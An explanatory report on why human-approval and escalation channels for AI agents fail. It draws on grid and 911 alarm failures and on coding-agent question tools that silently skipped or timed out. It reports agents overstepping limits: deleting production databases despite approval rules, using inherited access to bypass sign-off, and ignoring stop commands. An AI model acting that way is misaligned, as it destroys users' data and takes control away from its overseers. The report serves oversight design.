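# When AI systems ask for a human: how escalation channels fail

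## What an escalation channel is and where it can break

An escalation channel is everything between a system's decision to involve a person and that person's answer taking effect. Hospital monitors, burglar alarms and power-grid control rooms all have one. AI agents have brought such channels into ordinary office work because they take actions themselves, whereas earlier software mostly displayed results for users to act on.

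There is no settled definition of an AI agent, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable one. It defines an agent as a large language model, together with surrounding software, running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. The surrounding software, known as the harness, turns the model's text into actions. A developer can place a checkpoint in the harness that holds an action until a person approves it. The deployer chooses how many checkpoints to place. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital industries, describes a range of settings. At one end, a person reviews every action. Further along, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database. At the far end, it needs no approval, and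 people at most audit its work afterwards.

Checkpoints are needed because some actions can't be undone. In April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, deleted the company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent had used an access token the company held for managing web domains, which also allowed it to delete production data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends human approval wherever an error would have serious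 consequences, and gives the deletion of critical records as an example. Major agent platforms now include pauses for human approval.

### Approvals, questions and alarms

An AI system can send a person three kinds of message. An approval prompt holds one proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. A question requests information the system lacks. An alarm reports that something is or may be wrong and leaves the person to decide what to do.

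Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the first two in its developer documentation. Claude may need permission to delete files, or it may need to know which database to use for a new project. Either request pauses the agent until it gets a response. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of questions competing for attention. One coding agent has stopped work on a daily sales report to ask its user which time zone's midnight should count as the end of the day. Another has stopped to ask the same person whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

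Alarms are different because they don't stop anything by themselves. If nobody responds to a beeping monitor, the patient's condition keeps changing. Requests also differ in what triggers them. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, has an agent contact a human when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the step has irreversible effects, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowance of reasoning steps. Low confidence naturally leads to a question, and an irreversible step to an approval prompt. A request from an agent stuck in a loop is closer to an alarm, because the agent may have no particular action to approve and no clear question to ask.

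### One request, followed through the channel

Suppose an agent tidying a company's database proposes to delete a table that looks unused. But a billing program reads that table once a month, so the right answer is no. Six things have to go right for that answer to prevent the deletion.

An escalation channel works only if its trigger fires. A designer can rely on the model to ask when it is unsure, or on a rule in the harness, such as one that catches every deletion. A model that is wrong but confident is unlikely to ask. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the known faults of language models, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. The rule has to be in the harness because an agent can ignore its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform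 Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives, although its instructions forbade it to proceed without human approval. Even an enforced rule can be bypassed. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and so avoided the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

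The request must then reach a person, but it may go to a closed browser tab, a former employee's inbox or a crashed server. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a checklist for security designers, Lorrie Faith Cranor uses "interference" for anything that stops a message arriving as its sender intended, whether an attacker, a technical fault or noise. The worst version is a silent failure, which neither the sender nor the intended recipient can see. The agent's log shows a pending request, the reviewer's screen shows nothing, and neither looks abnormal. To guard against some of these failures, Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents on the company's cloud platform, advises storing pending approvals with the agent's saved state so that a dropped connection does not erase them.

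Someone then has to notice the message. Cranor splits this into switching attention to a warning and keeping it there long enough to take the warning in. People are more likely to miss an icon that changes colour than a dialog box that blocks all other work. But if every warning blocks work, frequent interruptions over minor hazards may teach people to ignore similar warnings about serious ones.

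Noticing a request is of little use unless the person can also judge it, which takes knowledge, context and authority. The reviewer in the example has to know what deleting a table does, be able to find out that the billing program reads this one, and be free to refuse even if a manager wants the clean-up finished today. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but cannot, in practice, judge independently. The request itself can supply some of the context. Under the *A2H* protocol, each request includes a reason, an account of what has happened and a statement of what the person needs to provide. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in plain language and points out their side effects. Such explanations help with obscure syntax but help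 less with a false premise. If the agent is working from the false assumption that nothing uses the table, its explanation will repeat the error.

The answer must also come in time. Latency is the delay between a request and its answer, including network delay, waiting and thinking time. For an approval prompt, a slow answer mostly wastes working hours, since the action is on hold. For an alarm, the harm may be done before anyone answers. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes agents that can reach an outside target before an alert goes out, a reviewer decides and a stop mechanism takes effect. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so almost any human reply would have come too late. A quick acknowledgement can be misleading, because someone who clicks "seen" after ten seconds may not understand the problem until ten minutes have passed, and the latency is then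 ten minutes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring the time to acknowledgement separately from the time to competent control, and counting what the agent did in between.

Finally, the agent has to receive the answer and obey it. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw begin deleting her email in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Wang and colleagues collected 695 reported incidents. In 42 of them, an attempted stop, override or handover failed to restore human control, and in 60, people could see the problem but had no real chance to intervene. These counts include only incidents that reached public databases, so they can't be used to estimate how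 often working channels fail.

The cases that follow take the links roughly in this order, from alarms that never reached anyone to approvals that nobody weighed.

### What happens when nobody answers

Every channel has a default on no answer, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. The system can wait, stop or go ahead.

While an agent waits for a reply, it doesn't take the action it asked about. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as halting execution until the human or other authority responds. Cloudflare offers a version that can keep a task waiting for months or years. The job may sit unfinished without anyone realising, so the company's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24.

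Under a stop default, the agent treats silence as a refusal once a time limit has passed. IMDA recommends denying the action when supervisors can't be reached or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. In the table example, the table is not deleted, and the agent abandons the clean-up or works around the table. Stopping is riskier halfway through a job. An agent that quits after copying half the records to a new system may leave the company worse off than if it had finished, and a vehicle that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

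If the default is to go ahead, the agent treats silence as consent and deletes the table. This default is a poor choice for deletions but a defensible one for small questions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent sends a question with set options and a preset answer, which it uses if nobody replies within the time window. How safe this is depends on the preset answer and on whether the person knew about the time limit. According to the revised release notes for Anthropic's coding agent, question dialogs no longer continue automatically unless the user opts into an idle timeout.

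### Multiplying the links

The probability that the whole channel works is the product of the probabilities of its links, each taken on the condition that all the earlier ones have worked:

P(channel works) = P(trigger fires) × P(delivered, given the trigger) × P(noticed, given delivery) × P(judged correctly, given notice) × P(in time, given a correct judgement) × P(obeyed, given a timely answer)

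If each of the six links works 95% of the time, the whole channel works about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so it fails about one time in four even though every link looks reliable. For the channel to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99.1% of the time. If the reviewer notices only half the messages and the other five links stay at 95%, the channel works only 39% of the time.

The default determines how much harm many of those failures do. In the table example, where the correct answer is no, a default of going ahead means that every failure ends in deletion, a 26% chance overall. With a default of stopping, the table survives if the request is lost, goes unnoticed or is answered too late. It is still deleted if the trigger never fires, the reviewer wrongly says yes, or the agent disobeys. The chance of deletion is then about 13%, so the safe default halves the risk in this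 example.

The condition attached to each term matters because a success rate measured in routine conditions may not hold in an emergency. A team that tests its paging system on a quiet afternoon learns how often messages get through when little else is happening. In an emergency, the fault that sets off an alarm may also take down the network that carries it, and a flood of alarms can wear out the person who receives them. In those cases, multiplying success rates from separate tests will overestimate how often the whole channel works.

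### Why most alerts can be false

A more sensitive trigger catches more real problems, but it usually raises more false alarms too. When real danger is rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Positive predictive value measures the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore receives 5,085 alerts, of which 90 are real. The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, is only about 1.8%, even though most people would call the detector good based on its two error rates.

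Even if the detector caught every dangerous action, the positive predictive value would rise only to about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%, but more than five in six alerts would still be false. A rule that stops every deletion causes a similar problem. It flags exactly what its designer intended, but if most deletions are harmless, the reviewer mostly sees requests that should be approved. Alerts that need no intervention, whether they are false or true but unimportant, are called non-actionable alerts.

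Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many that needed no action. It makes them less likely to notice a request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It weakens people's judgement, and it can grow when the machine has a good record. Rubber-stamping is approving a request without evaluating it.

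Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from approval records alone. IMDA suggests watching how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But with the figures above, even a perfectly careful reviewer would reject fewer than 2 requests in 100, so a week's records might not distinguish them from someone who approves everything without looking. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* proposes testing reviewers more directly by planting prohibited requests among the real ones and counting how many they reject.

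## Alarms that failed silently in the 2003 blackout and the 2014 emergency-call outage

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where control-room operators at the utility FirstEnergy had worked for much of the afternoon without knowing that their alarms had failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, interviews and equipment records.

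FirstEnergy's operators could not watch every line and generator on the grid at once, so they relied on alarms to know where to look. The company's energy management system collected measurements and raised an alarm when a switch changed state or a value passed its limit.

### FirstEnergy's control room, minute by minute

FirstEnergy's operators received their last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled, and no further alarms sounded, appeared on the screens or printed in the log. The rest of the system went on collecting mostly accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the same data by paging through their many displays, but they saw no reason to.

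From about 14:20 some remote terminals in substations stopped working, and each failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A standby server took over its software, including the alarm program, which was still stalled, and 13 minutes later the standby failed too. Both server failures also paged the IT staff, who acted on the pages but did not run the power grid. The task force found no sign that they told the control room anything, either when they began repairs at 14:54 or when they finished at 15:08. The IT staff should have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, though the company told investigators that they did not realise this until 15:42. The system had no function for warning operators that its alarms had failed.

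The control room had other signs of the failure. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds. Chart recorders kept scrolling but drew flat lines at the last value they had received, and there is no indication that any operator noticed. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed it. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not check with the operators whether alarms had come back.

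Meanwhile, at 14:32, a neighbouring utility, AEP, called FirstEnergy to ask about a shared high-voltage line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its own end, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there were no alarms and so no visible problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat part of its own evidence as a fluke.

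Before the 2003 blackout, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Around 15:35 a power plant, a nuclear plant and another FirstEnergy control centre called the company's control room operators about electrical disturbances. At 15:36 the regional grid coordinator, MISO, called them about an overload. The operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on someone else's network.

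At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the IT staff that nothing was updating and that they had "something seriously sick". (In another passage of the task force's report, the IT staff called the control room with the news.) They discussed a full restart, which later proved to be the only fix, but decided against it because it would have left them with even fewer tools while the grid was precarious. Around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. At 16:05:57 a fourth 345-kilovolt line shut down under overload, and after that FirstEnergy could no longer have stopped the cascade by cutting off customers.

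MISO might have caught the problem, but one of its own tools had also failed silently. While repairing the program that estimates the condition of the regional grid, an analyst had turned off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes. He got the program working, forgot to turn the setting back on, and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, and the program was not fully working again until 16:04.

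Working alarms would not have guaranteed a different outcome. The task force's modelling indicates that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed, but the company had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and few switches it could operate remotely. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability body, NERC, goes further, rejecting "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blaming the decisions of people and organisations. That is a fair assignment of responsibility, but the operators still needed to know they had an emergency before they could decide how to respond.

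### A bug with a window of milliseconds

GE Energy, which made FirstEnergy's system, took about eight weeks to find the fault. It was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Suppose two clerks each copy the same page of a ledger, add an entry and put their copy back. The clerk who finishes last erases the other's entry. Programs normally prevent this with a lock that lets only one process write at a time. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

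More testing might well have missed the bug, because it appeared only when the two processes collided within milliseconds. According to GE, its customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering it, and engineers reproduced it only by adding delays to slow the system down.

An endless loop is harder for monitoring to detect than a crash because the program stays on the list of running processes instead of disappearing from it. It passes any check that only tests whether it is running, which is probably why the 15:08 diagnostics looked healthy.

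### Why silence passed for good news

An alarm system that produces output only when something is wrong looks the same on a quiet day as when it has failed. FirstEnergy's operators had long been used to quiet days. The alarm program had failed before, but not in this way.

Their mistake could seem reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an operator puts the chance that a particular line is out at 1% and the chance that the alarm program is dead at 0.1%, and assumes that a working program always reports a lost line. If there is no alarm, the chance that the line is out drops to about 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that callers always report a lost line but wrongly report a working line as lost 1% of the time. One call then raises the chance only to about 0.1%, so dismissing it looks sensible. A second independent caller raises it to about 9%, and a third to about 91%. If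 the line is out, the alarm program must be dead too, because a working program would have reported the loss.

Operators had to combine the information from separate calls, and in Ohio nobody did this in time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calls the lack of information sharing among operators the most critical factor in the delay. One operator sat across the hall from the others, each kept a separate handwritten log, and they rarely told each other what callers had reported. The control room also had no wall map of lines and plants, which many control rooms have.

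### The counter in Englewood

Thousands of alarms did go out during the 2014 failure. Intrado, a company that routes calls to the US emergency number 911, ran a hub in Englewood, Colorado. The hub's software gave a serial number to each call bound for a call centre on an older type of phone line, up to a limit its programmers had set. IEEE Spectrum's *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage Terrifying* puts that limit at 40 million. The counter reached it at 23:54 Pacific time on 9 April 2014. The software then stopped assigning lines, and calls to those centres timed out.

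*April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes what followed. There was no alarm for an hour. Alarms began at 00:54, but the server classed them as low-level, a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted. Washington State's emergency-call office put the number of alarms at 4,500, and the monitoring system bundled them into a summary. Intrado's staff did not understand what had failed. Because of the low rating, the system also did not switch automatically to a duplicate hub in Miami.

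CenturyLink, the phone company that held Washington State's 911 contract and subcontracted to Intrado, warned Intrado that calls were failing. The FCC's report gives the time of the warning as 00:58 in one place and about 02:00 in another. An unrelated fault in Oregon then misled both companies for several hours. Intrado found the cause at about 06:00 and switched traffic to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once. More than 6,600 calls had failed to reach the 81 affected call centres, which served over 11 million people in seven states. Nobody appears to have died as a result.

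The FCC calls the 2014 outage a silent failure, although some callers heard a busy signal and there were alarms for anyone who knew how to read them. The call centres had less evidence of a problem, because a lack of calls after midnight may just mean a quiet night. Centres in northern California learned of the outage only when FCC investigators contacted them. As a back-up warning, CenturyLink emailed centres across Washington at about 03:00, but one county reported that many of the messages had wrong addresses. Several centres that phoned CenturyLink spent half an hour on hold.

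A company called TCS supplied routing instructions for emergency calls from Comcast's internet phone customers. Each instruction should have led to a location lookup by the call centre that answered, but that night there were far fewer lookups than instructions, which set off an alarm at TCS. TCS told Comcast at 02:45, and the two companies diverted Comcast's calls to a centre staffed by TCS, more than three hours before Intrado found the fault.

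### Heartbeats and end-to-end tests

The usual remedy for an alarm system that can fail silently is a heartbeat, a signal that the alarm program sends to a separate monitor at a fixed interval. If no signal arrives within a set time, the monitor alerts the operators by a route that does not pass through the alarm program, such as a siren or a pager on another network. A manual from DPS Telecom, which sells alarm-monitoring equipment, shows a heartbeat set to every ten minutes. At that rate, a monitor that raised an alarm after two missed signals would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators by about 14:34, half an hour before they lost the first of the three lines.

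That assumes the heartbeat would have stopped. Programmers often give the signal its own timer, which can keep running while the main loop is stuck. It is safer to send the signal only after the program has completed a real task, such as processing a dummy event and producing the correct alarm. Even this might not have helped in Englewood, where the hub was still routing calls to centres with newer, internet-based lines. A heartbeat also can't show that a serious alarm has a low priority, or that the warning is going to the IT department.

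Monitoring the results of the work catches more failures. After the 2014 outage, Intrado added an alarm based on the percentage of calls that its hub completes in each 15-minute period, which should catch a large failure whatever its cause. It may still miss a small one. If calls failed only in Columbia County, Washington, which has about 4,000 residents, the percentage for a hub serving several states would barely change. The percentage also excludes calls that fail before they reach the hub.

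An end-to-end test checks the whole alarm path, including the person who responds. The tester creates a labelled fake event at the start of the path, such as a simulated line failure or a test call to 911. The event goes through the same collection, processing and display as a real one, and the person on duty has to acknowledge it. If they don't do so within a set time, a second system contacts someone else by another route. The acknowledgement has to come from the person who would handle a real event, because at FirstEnergy the IT staff could have answered every page without the operators learning that the alarms had failed.

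Such a test can pass while most real messages fail. In the three states for which the FCC gives figures, 709 of 2,347 emergency calls from landlines got through during the outage, probably by way of Miami, but only 43 of 3,598 calls from mobile phones did. A single test call from a landline could have succeeded, so each kind of route needs its own test.

A daily test at noon would not have detected FirstEnergy's alarm failure until the next day. An hourly test would have caught it sooner, but 24 acknowledgements a day could cause alert fatigue. A sensible compromise is to test the technical path automatically every few minutes and involve a person once or twice a shift. For an AI agent, the harness could send the reviewer a harmless dummy request at the start of each session and block risky actions until the reviewer answers. This would catch some cases where a coding tool's prompts never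 reach the screen, but it would not test how well the reviewer judges real requests.

### What regulators required afterwards

NERC ordered FirstEnergy to install the fix for its alarm program and to develop the ability to cut 1,500 megawatts of demand within ten minutes. It also required at least five days of emergency training a year for grid operators across the industry. The task force recommended that FirstEnergy's IT staff make no change affecting the monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent.

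Federal regulators did not approve a general rule about failed alarms until September 2016, 13 years after the blackout. NERC (2016) recounts that a group formed in 2004 reported in 2008, and that work on a standard began in 2009, paused in 2011 and resumed in 2015. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat monitors as an example. The monitor may be part of the same system, as long as it keeps working when the alarm processor stalls. The rule does not require test alarms that an operator must acknowledge.

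The FCC had adopted new 911 reliability rules only four months before the outage, in response to a storm in June 2012 (FCC, 2014). Its report on the Englewood failure recommended closer supervision of subcontractors by 911 contract holders and industry best practices for the move to internet-based systems. In the settlements that followed, CenturyLink, the contract holder, agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado, whose software had failed, agreed to pay $1.4 million, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Fines CenturyLink and Intrado $17.4 Million For Multi-State 911 Outage*.

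## Coding agents that carried on when nobody answered

In spring 2026, a fault in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, led the agent to treat silence as permission to continue. FirstEnergy's operators had made a similar mistake when they took silence to mean that all was well.

### Cursor's false skips

When Cursor's agent needs a decision from the user, it can use a tool called AskQuestion. The tool shows a card with one or more questions and should make the agent wait until the user answers or clicks Skip. DevinBaillie (2026), a user, reported in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* that the agent sometimes received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when the user had clicked nothing. A real skip produces the same text, so the agent couldn't tell the difference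 and carried on while the card was still on the screen.

In one overnight session, a card with four questions resolved itself after about 44 seconds. DevinBaillie then ran eight probes over about 15 hours, trying four kinds of card twice each and submitting no answers. All eight ended in a false skip:

| Card | Delay, first run | Delay, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions, one choice each | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 39 min |
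| Two questions, one choice each | 18 min | 2 h 20 min |
| One question with a long text | 21 min | 2 h 19 min |
| Four questions, several choices each | 3 h 17 min | 2 h 3 min |

The two-question card lasted more than seven times as long in the second run as in the first, so neither the kind of card nor a fixed timer explains the delays. Sleep mode was not the cause either, because two of the false skips came while DevinBaillie was using the computer.

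At least once, the false skip came while DevinBaillie was typing. The question had already closed behind the scenes, so clicking Continue had no effect and the agent never received the answers. *askTool timeout should be disableable* describes a user losing long typed answers in the same way, and feeling pressed to reply fast because nothing showed how much time was left. In *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*, Dillon_Evertsen took a phone call and about ten minutes later noticed the agent changing files. The agent had chosen the option it recommended. The editor showed no stop button, apparently because it still treated the agent as paused.

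Cursor confirmed the cause in a reply to DevinBaillie. A pending question depends on a network connection between the editor and Cursor's servers, which can drop after a period without traffic. Cursor's code for reviewing terminal commands and file edits checked for a lost connection, but its code for questions did not. When the connection dropped, the software closed the question with an empty result, which it converted into the skip message. This probably also explains why typing did not help, since a draft answer sends nothing to the agent until the user submits it.

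The fix took longer than Cursor's staff expected. In June an employee told the user who had reported the fault in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that recent builds no longer skipped questions automatically. The user tested version 3.7.40 with the question card untouched, with an answer half typed, and with an option selected but not submitted. In all three cases the agent still received a false report that the user had skipped the question. Staff promised Dillon_Evertsen a fix in version 3.8, but the fault was still present in 3.9.8.

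DevinBaillie had meanwhile worked around the problem with a written rule telling the agent to ignore the skip message, ask again in plain text and end its turn. The rule worked for DevinBaillie, but Cursor's staff warned skizadi_yahoo, in *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, that no such rule was reliable, because the software itself could lose the waiting state. Cursor's fix keeps the connection alive while a question is pending and leaves the question open if the connection drops anyway. Cursor told DevinBaillie that the agent waits for a reply from version 3.10 onwards.

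### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar tool called AskUserQuestion. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, Anthropic deliberately added a 60-second time limit to the tool's questions. The release notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes but not this one. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an outside analysis of the released program, found new settings for countdowns and timeouts when a user is away from the keyboard.

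nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* describes how the timer worked, drawing on an inspection of the code by the developer Olaf Alders. (The site promotes no-code platforms as a safer alternative.) After a minute without a reply, the model received a message that the user might be away, followed by the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the card looked as if it would wait indefinitely. If someone answered part of a set of questions and then stepped away, Claude Code submitted the partial answers and the model guessed the rest.

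Approval prompts had no such timer. But some users approve certain commands in advance or run Claude Code in bypass mode, in which it acts without asking for approval. For these users, the agent might stop only to ask whether to install new code on a test system or the live one.

A complaint filed on 2 July drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, later explained on the forum Hacker News that users had told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that colleagues who tried the timer liked it. He apologised and said the timer should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He wrote that he "did not really intend" the question tool as a safety gate, but realised that some users had come to treat it as one.

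In the same discussion, one user described looking up the answer in product documentation on a second screen and finding that the agent had already moved on. Another noted that Claude Code does not save a version of the files when it stops to ask, so an edit based on a wrong guess could overwrite unsaved changes. Several people sympathised with the aim because they had left a job to run for hours and returned to find it stuck on an early question. One defender argued that nobody should rely on the model's decision to ask as their only protection, and that limits should be set outside the model. That is sound advice about dangerous actions, but it doesn't excuse making the change unannounced when users had learned to expect that questions would wait for an answer.

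Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200, so questions now wait indefinitely unless the user chooses a time limit. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates that version to 3 July. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) gives 60 seconds, five minutes and ten minutes as examples of limits. The setting works only in a user's own settings file, so a shared project can't impose it on a team. When the time runs out, the agent takes whichever option is selected on the card.

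There is little evidence that the old default survived the reversal. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) reported on 9 July that Claude Code had answered its own questions three times that day. The post does not give the version. It says the setting to disable the timer requires version 2.1.200 or later, but that version already waits by default, so the incidents probably happened on an older one.

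According to nocode.tech, the timer code was still in version 2.1.211, though switched off, and the old undocumented variables could still override the user's setting. On 9 November Anthropic closed one related route, so a program that runs Claude Code can no longer answer a question with a reply that sets the undocumented timeout field.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide the software vendor Aident published under a pen name, explains that the model can set a time limit on a question, after which the program may answer it automatically. As of 31 July, OpenAI offered no setting to disable this. The guide suggests telling the model not to set a limit and, in case it does anyway, adding a small script that deletes the limit before the question appears.

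### Requests that nobody could see or answer

An agent can also wait indefinitely for an answer to a question that nobody has seen. *Co-work teammate silently stalls when agent calls AskUserQuestion* describes this in Anthropic's desktop app. The agent sent a question, but the app never displayed it, and the agent hung. The system logged a stall after five minutes, but the user could not see that either. The suggested workaround was to tell the agent to avoid the question tool and either send its question another way or rely on its own judgement. A lost request can therefore lead users to give up some control to get the work moving.

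Anthropic's autumn 2026 release notes list several related faults in Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on a remote computer. One, which Anthropic fixed on 6 October, could lose people's answers to approval prompts. Some connected services ask the user to fill in a form or open a link. Until Anthropic added cards for both around the start of November, users of cloud sessions saw neither kind of request, and the sessions cancelled the forms.

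Even a visible question may be impossible to answer. Aident's *Claude Code AskUserQuestion Frozen?* advises users whose question cards get stuck on the screen to press Ctrl+C once, which frees them without ending the session, and to ask Claude for plain options without previews. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in *[Bug] Antigravity gets stuck on "Waiting for user input" during file search* that the agent stalled during ordinary searches. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem.

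An agent that is correctly waiting for an answer can look as if it has crashed. In August, after Cursor had fixed its false skips, a user reported in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* that the loading indicator disappeared and the session seemed frozen. Cursor's staff explained that the agent had paused for an answer, and advised reloading the window if no question card was visible. A status line such as "waiting for you since 14:10" would help users recognise a pause, but it would also need to link to the question so that they could see what the agent needed.

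In business software, a request may also fail because the system is short of capacity. Agents built with UiPath, which sells office automation software, can create an escalation task for a person to complete. UiPath's *Escalations* explains that opening the task starts a job on a server, which needs a free "runtime", a slot for running automated work. It warns that "if all runtimes are in use, the escalation task fails to load." A qualified reviewer may therefore be available but unable to see the request. This is most likely at busy times, which may also be when agents escalate most. Suppose ten jobs occupy all ten slots and each needs an approval to finish. If jobs keep their slots while they wait, no reviewer can open a task and no job can end. Reserving slots for reviewers would prevent this.

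A task can also load correctly but have nobody handling it. UiPath lets a designer assign escalations to a specific user. If that person goes on leave or changes jobs, the task may sit in a list that nobody checks. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval systems with no time limit or escalation path among common design mistakes, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable.

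### What each default costs

The right default on no answer depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action.

| Default | Reversible action, such as editing a saved file | Irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Loses time, perhaps a whole night over a small choice | Loses time but leaves the data intact |
| Stop | Leaves the task unfinished and may require a restart | Leaves the data intact, though stopping midway can cause trouble |
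| Go ahead | Costs some rework if the guess is wrong | Can cause a permanent loss if the guess is wrong |

Going ahead costs less on average than waiting if

(chance of a wrong guess) × (cost of a wrong guess) < (cost of the delay)

Suppose an agent asks in the evening which of two layouts to use for a report, and nobody will answer for eight hours. If it guesses wrong 30% of the time and a wrong guess takes an hour to redo, guessing loses 18 minutes on average, so it should guess. Now suppose it asks whether to delete a database that would take 2,000 hours of work to rebuild. Even if it guesses wrong only 1% of the time, guessing loses 20 hours on average, which is more than the eight hours lost by waiting. The real risk is probably higher than 1%, because an agent usually asks when it is unsure. A company that can't survive losing the database should not decide by the average.

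Programmers can easily undo an edit if they have saved the previous version, but Claude Code users who had not done so risked losing work. Users also need to know that there is something to undo. In the thread that DevinBaillie started, another user described coming back to find files changed and the agent's question recorded in the transcript as skipped by the user. Anyone who read that transcript later would have little reason to check the agent's guess.

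In January 2026 Cursor began letting its agent ask a question and keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the reply. For example, an agent that needs to know where to store customers' photos can build the sign-in page while it waits. Less time is lost this way, though the agent may misjudge which parts depend on the answer.

A setting that Anthropic added on 6 November makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for approval, and then carry on with the job. This suits unattended work because the agent can look for a safer method or skip that step. However, the agent may finish the job without a step the user would have approved.

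One participant in the Hacker News discussion with Thariq argued that Claude Code's question tool handles permission, missing information and preferences, and that these should not share a timeout policy. That seems right. If an agent lacks permission to delete something, it should wait or treat the action as denied. If it lacks a fact, such as which account to charge, it should wait and do other work. If it only needs a preference, such as a chart's colour, it can choose after a reasonable time and tell the user what it chose. Mercer similarly recommends that an unattended agent pick the narrowest option for read-only research but wait for explicit approval before it writes data, sends messages, spends money or deletes anything.

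### Time limits and backup approvers

When a request for a human times out, the system can pass it to someone else instead of guessing. AWS recommends that the system pause the task and send the request to a reviewer. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system notifies a second reviewer or a manager, or falls back to a safe action, which usually means blocking the operation.

If the first reviewer answers 80% of requests in time and the backup answers 80% of the rest in time, 96% of requests get a timely answer. That assumes the two are unavailable for unrelated reasons. A backup in the same office may be asleep at the same hours, and one who gets requests through the same broken app won't see them either. A backup in another time zone with a separate means of contact is more useful, if they have the knowledge and authority to decide.

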